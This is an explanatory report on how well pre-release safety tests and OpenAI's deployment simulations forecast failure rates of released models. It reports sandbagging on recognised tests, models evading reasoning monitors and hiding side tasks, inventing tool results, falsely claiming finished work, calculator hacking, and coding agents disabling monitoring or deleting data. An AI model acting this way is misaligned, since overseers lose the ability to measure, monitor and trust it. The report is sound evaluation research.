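A model that recognises a test could also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of test runs as tests, it scores 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%. A second model that completes 40% of the tasks without sandbagging would look more dangerous. But if the first model mistakes only 5% of runs in deployment for tests, it would complete 58.5% of the tasks there.

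A tester might notice that the first model did twice as well in the runs it didn't recognise as tests, but would have no such runs to compare if the model recognised them all. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models now distinguish tests from deployment more often.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitoring covered everyday work, where a model has less reason to hide its abilities than in a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

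Sandbagging could also distort measurements of how well models recognise tests. Li and colleagues point out that asking models whether a record comes from a test works only if they answer honestly, and that nobody has yet checked whether they do.

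## Forecasts checked against what happened after release

The most direct way to check how well tests forecast deployment is to record a forecast, release the model and count the failures. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for successive GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. They looked at kinds of harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Tests built from difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases (54%), little better than chance. When the researchers instead had each new model answer real conversations from an earlier release, they correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases (92%).

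The second method, deployment simulation, predicts whether a failure will become more or less common, which is a rank forecast about two models. It also gives ratio and rate forecasts, which were less successful.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from the current model's recent traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
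2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the list of failures and the grading instructions, then use the share of replies with each failure as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The mix of conversations already matches what users produce, so the forecast needs no reweighting. GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these conversations as in real use. The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react. In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

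Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly. It therefore doesn't cover companies that run agents on their own codebases.

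They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

The error factor of a rate forecast was the larger of the forecast and the actual rate, divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error factor of 2. To avoid division by zero, each rate was calculated as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of failures in N replies.

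### What the difficult prompts predicted

OpenAI's difficult prompts are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Each release comes with a safety report, called a system card, in which OpenAI reports how the new model handles these prompts. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of disallowed content.

The 13 cases come from three releases, and some categories appear more than once. The difficult prompts gave six wrong forecasts, three of them for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the forecast was no change each time. Excluding extremism, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9 of 10.

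In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time, so the simulation's advantage is likely but not certain. The advantage disappears in the 14 cases where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, with the difficult prompts right nine times and the simulation eight.

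The difficult prompts don't give a rate forecast directly, because OpenAI chose them for being hard. To get one, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(rate in deployment) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

They estimated α and β from the three earlier models and then put in GPT-5.4's test result. If α is 1, a model that fails twice as many of the prompts should fail twice as often in deployment. Each cell for a model in this table gives its failure rate on the difficult prompts, followed by its failures per 100,000 replies in deployment:

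| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4%, 31.0 | 16.3%, 23.6 | 7.7%, 13.2 | 0.0%, 11.4 | 0.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8%, 35.2 | 4.1%, 19.7 | 2.1%, 24.9 | 2.9%, 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Sexual content | 5.4%, 69.4 | 6.6%, 53.0 | 3.9%, 88.7 | 6.7%, 110.2 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the forecast was 16 times too low. For the other two categories, α is negative (about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content). Among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the prompts failed less often in deployment. GPT-5.4 failed more of the sexual content prompts than any of them, so its forecast from the line was low, at about half the actual rate. Three points are too few to show whether the downward slope is real, but a forecaster would have had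 no better evidence for assuming an upward one.

The simulation gave the better rate forecast in six of the nine categories.

### Compared with assuming no change

An even simpler forecast is that every failure will be as common as it was in the previous release. It requires no testing of the new model, and the simulation was no more accurate overall.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how unlikely it made the actual count:

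score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies in six categories:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
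| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it knows are made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was most accurate for tool results, where the rate tripled almost exactly as predicted. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who compared it with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected calculator hacking to fall to about a sixth of that rate, but it more than tripled.

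The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures, so a single category could change the average score a lot. The simulation would have had the better average if the made-up facts category had been left out, but its average would have been much worse without its success on tool results. The experiment can't show that either method is better in general.

Across all 20 categories, the median error factor was about 1.5 for both the simulation and assuming no change. The largest was 21 for the simulation and about 5 for assuming no change. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between simulated and actual rates over three releases. Because some failures are 100 times as common as others, any forecast that reflects this difference will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when using the previous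 release's rates as the forecast.

The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This contrast partly follows from how the groups are defined, because the no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a category belongs to.

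Before release, a developer sees only the predicted changes. The simulation predicted that the rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's actual rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of the eight moved in the predicted direction. That share is lower than 92%, but it measures how often the direction was right when the simulation predicted a large change, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to trust such a prediction.

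### A forecast updated after release

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the actual rates.

After seeing the results, they found two mistakes. One was in the forecasts from difficult prompts, which improved once they fixed it. The other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

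| Forecasts | Better than no change | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were better. Only the March forecasts are a strict test of prediction before release, and they don't establish an advantage over either alternative. The researchers say the corrected result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Both corrections made their own method look worse, which is a reason to trust their account.

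Shorter accounts omit some of these details. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with the previous release's rates.

### Separating two sources of error

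A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce ChatGPT faithfully, or because people talk to the new model differently than they talked to the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered its own users' conversations again. Any difference between that simulation and GPT-5.4's actual rates must come from the environment, apart from chance. The full error is then a product:

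forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / actual rate)

The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can partly cancel. If changed conversations alone would make a forecast double the actual rate, and the environment alone would make it a third of the actual rate, the two together make it two thirds of the actual rate, an error factor of only 1.5.

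The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT.

The figure of 2.5 suggests that conversations changed little enough between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the old ones to be useful for forecasting. But these were two versions of the same product, released only a few months apart. A much more capable model, or one with new tools, might change people's requests far more.

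Failure rates also drifted while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more within one release than from one release to the next. The change between releases was larger only in the categories that varied most. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts during this period, so the drift may not have come from users alone. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the newest might have been better. Thomas and colleagues similarly found that the latest test score usually forecasts the next one better than an average of old scores.

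### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. For a given kind of failure, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A buyer who relied on these forecasts would therefore pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

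Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They ranked the models in each category by WildChat rate and by actual rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Of the forecast rates, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use, although much older models had originally answered those conversations.

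Forecast errors were about 37 times larger in six categories of agent-related failure, including misstated tool results and false claims of finished work, than in the other categories. This is another lack of overlap, since WildChat contains few conversations involving agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside researchers also can't read the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misbehaviour. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error factor in those categories only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

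Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Anthropic's automated audit, Petri, had also covered 11 of these models, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement doesn't show that either test forecasts failures in deployment, because nobody compared the rankings with the other developers' actual failure rates. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured its own family. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

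### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the files and services it used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the second model four aids:

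- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The test of realism gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

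A simulation can pass this test and still give bad forecasts. Suppose the simulated tools deny access in 2% of calls and the real ones in 6%. Each simulated session would look normal, but the agent would have about a third as many chances to work around a refusal. The judge and the tool simulator were versions of the same model, so the judge may have missed mistakes it would make itself. The original session helps least when the new model takes different actions from the old one, which is when new failures are most likely.

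Comparing the simulation's failure rates with known ones is a better check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. This is evidence that the simulation is faithful for a model that OpenAI has already deployed. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they did not report how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved after release. The forecasts for coding agents are therefore still unvalidated, unlike those for ChatGPT.

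### Later releases

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. The figure is for the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in the product, where other safeguards also operate.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) changed the method. It compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's actual rates. The harassment figures for GPT-5.4 show why this can help. The simulations gave 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The actual rates were much higher, at 56.0 and 63.4, but the simulations correctly suggested that little would change.

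The developer can forecast the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's actual rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. The result is 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or 54.4, which reduces the error factor from 1.7 to 1.2. But the method helps only if the simulation is wrong by the same factor for both models. In the nine categories with published figures for both simulations, it would have reduced GPT-5.4's error in four and left it unchanged or increased it in five.

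The new method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that simulations suggested Sol, when acting as an agent, would exceed what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

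The same card could have checked the April forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. For harassment, the July card put Sol at 8.6 per 100,000 and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5, which the April card had put at 56. Most of that drop probably came from the change in method rather than from the models. If OpenAI keeps improving the simulation without keeping the old version running, it will not be able to check its forecasts.

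OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer (95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 69%, if the runs are independent). Astra's runs mentioned being tested more often than Sol's, but the gap in flagged runs was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's run did so.

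The conventional tests in the same card gave the same ranking but larger gaps. In the first, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In the second, Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Sol's failure rate divided by Astra's was infinite in the first test, 3.4 in the second and 2.1 in the simulation. These are different failures, so the ratios need not match, but a company that applied the first ratio to everyday coding would have expected no serious misbehaviour from Astra, and the simulation still produced 34 flags. The card came out on the day of the release, too early to compare any of these gaps with actual use.

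### When the grader is wrong

Even after release, nobody knows the true failure rates. The "actual" rates above are the shares of real replies that a grader flagged. If the grader misses half of all failures both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast can match the "actual" rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

False alarms matter most for rare failures. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000 would produce 2 of those 3.7. False alarms also hide improvements. If true failures fell from 10 to 2 per 100,000 replies and the grader added 10 false alarms per 100,000 each time, the measured rate would fall only from 20 to 12.

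OpenAI measured some of these errors in the monitor for its coding agents. Over repeated runs on 21 real sessions that people had labelled as serious misbehaviour, the monitor rated 97.6% as serious. It rated 69% of 63 borderline sessions as serious. The researchers then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases at some level, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and people mainly reviewed cases rated serious.

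Errors that differ between models distort a comparison more than errors they share. OpenAI's process for removing personal details from conversations may lead a grader to conclude that a model has invented facts, and OpenAI suspects that this affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. The comparison between Astra and Sol has a similar weakness, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious failures and only 45% of Astra's. The true numbers would then be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, which is a much smaller gap. Such detection rates are consistent with the published counts.

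Reviewers could check a random sample of real replies, but rare failures would seldom appear in it. They can instead check the replies that the grader flagged, which reveals its false alarms but not the failures it missed.

### Failures without past conversations

Deployment simulation can only find failures that old conversations bring out. The search for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4's real replies found none. Williams and colleagues calculated that a new kind of failure occurring in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared ten or more times in their sample of 700,000. They assumed that the search catches everything that appears ten times. The evidence is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was a single, fairly common failure that they already knew about when they ran the search.

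At this scale, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but this still requires old conversations that resemble the risky ones.

A new product has no such conversations. When a developer first connects a model to customers' email, for example, its logs contain no requests to search or send messages. Relevant conversations are also scarce for unusual work inside a laboratory. OpenAI reports that its earlier models misbehaved more seriously than usual in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that difficult problems from a hacking benchmark were central to the incident. A random sample of everyday coding sessions would contain few such problems.

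All the comparisons with actual failure rates in this section come from OpenAI, and no other developer appears to have published a similar test of its own forecasts. Outside researchers can replay public conversations with any model, but they need the developer's logs to check the result. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to measure how well public conversations predict their models' failures, which would help show whether the results hold outside ChatGPT.
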